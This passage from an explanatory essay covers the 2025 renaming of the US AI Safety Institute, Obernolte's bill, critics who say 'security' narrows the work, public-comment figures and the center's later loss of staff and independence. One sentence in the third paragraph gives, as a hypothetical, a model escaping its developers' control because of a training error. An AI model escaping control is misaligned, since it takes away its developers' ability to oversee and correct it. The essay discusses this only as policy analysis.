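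Some of the institute's supporters in Congress also wanted a different name. In early February 2025, four months before Commerce renamed the institute, the Republican Jay Obernolte said he would reintroduce a bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, according to Axios. His 2026 bill, which also avoided "safety", passed its committee unanimously. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly told MacKenzie after the British renaming that the title might change but "the work needs to go on".

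Renaming the institute was a reasonable strategy, but it did not save the institute in 2025, because the most serious threat to its staff had passed by March, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. In May, officials were drafting a plan that kept most of its responsibilities under a name that still included "Safety". The new name may have helped later by letting Republicans vote for the center without endorsing a word their leaders had attacked.

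Critics of the renaming thought it would narrow the work. Responding to the British decision in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy explained that "safety" covers general harms, including those from faulty technology, while "security" usually implies an attacker. A model that escapes its developers' control because of a training error is a safety problem with no attacker. The Action Plan did call for research on control, but that research is less obviously the responsibility of an office named for standards and innovation.

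The center may also have lost some trust outside industry. Carvão and colleagues analyzed the 10,068 public comments on the Action Plan and found that close to 94% of civil society groups emphasized the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of large technology companies favored faster development. Those civil society groups had reason to feel that Commerce had stopped listening to them. The figures can't show how many Americans noticed or disliked the new name, because people who send comments to the government are not a cross-section of the public.

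The name is harder to blame for the center's loss of staff and independence. The Associated Press report that ABC News published in November 2026 mentions departures but does not connect them to the renaming. The center was also small and poorly funded, and AI companies could pay its researchers far more. Many of its publications were halted and it began reporting informally to the White House a year or more after the renaming, mostly because of security concerns and competition between offices. The less controversial name did not protect the center from officials who wanted control of its work.

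Most of the harm from the renaming probably came from the reason Lutnick gave for it. He mentioned censorship, which put an accusation against the institute into the official account of its history. He could have said instead that the new name better described the center's work.
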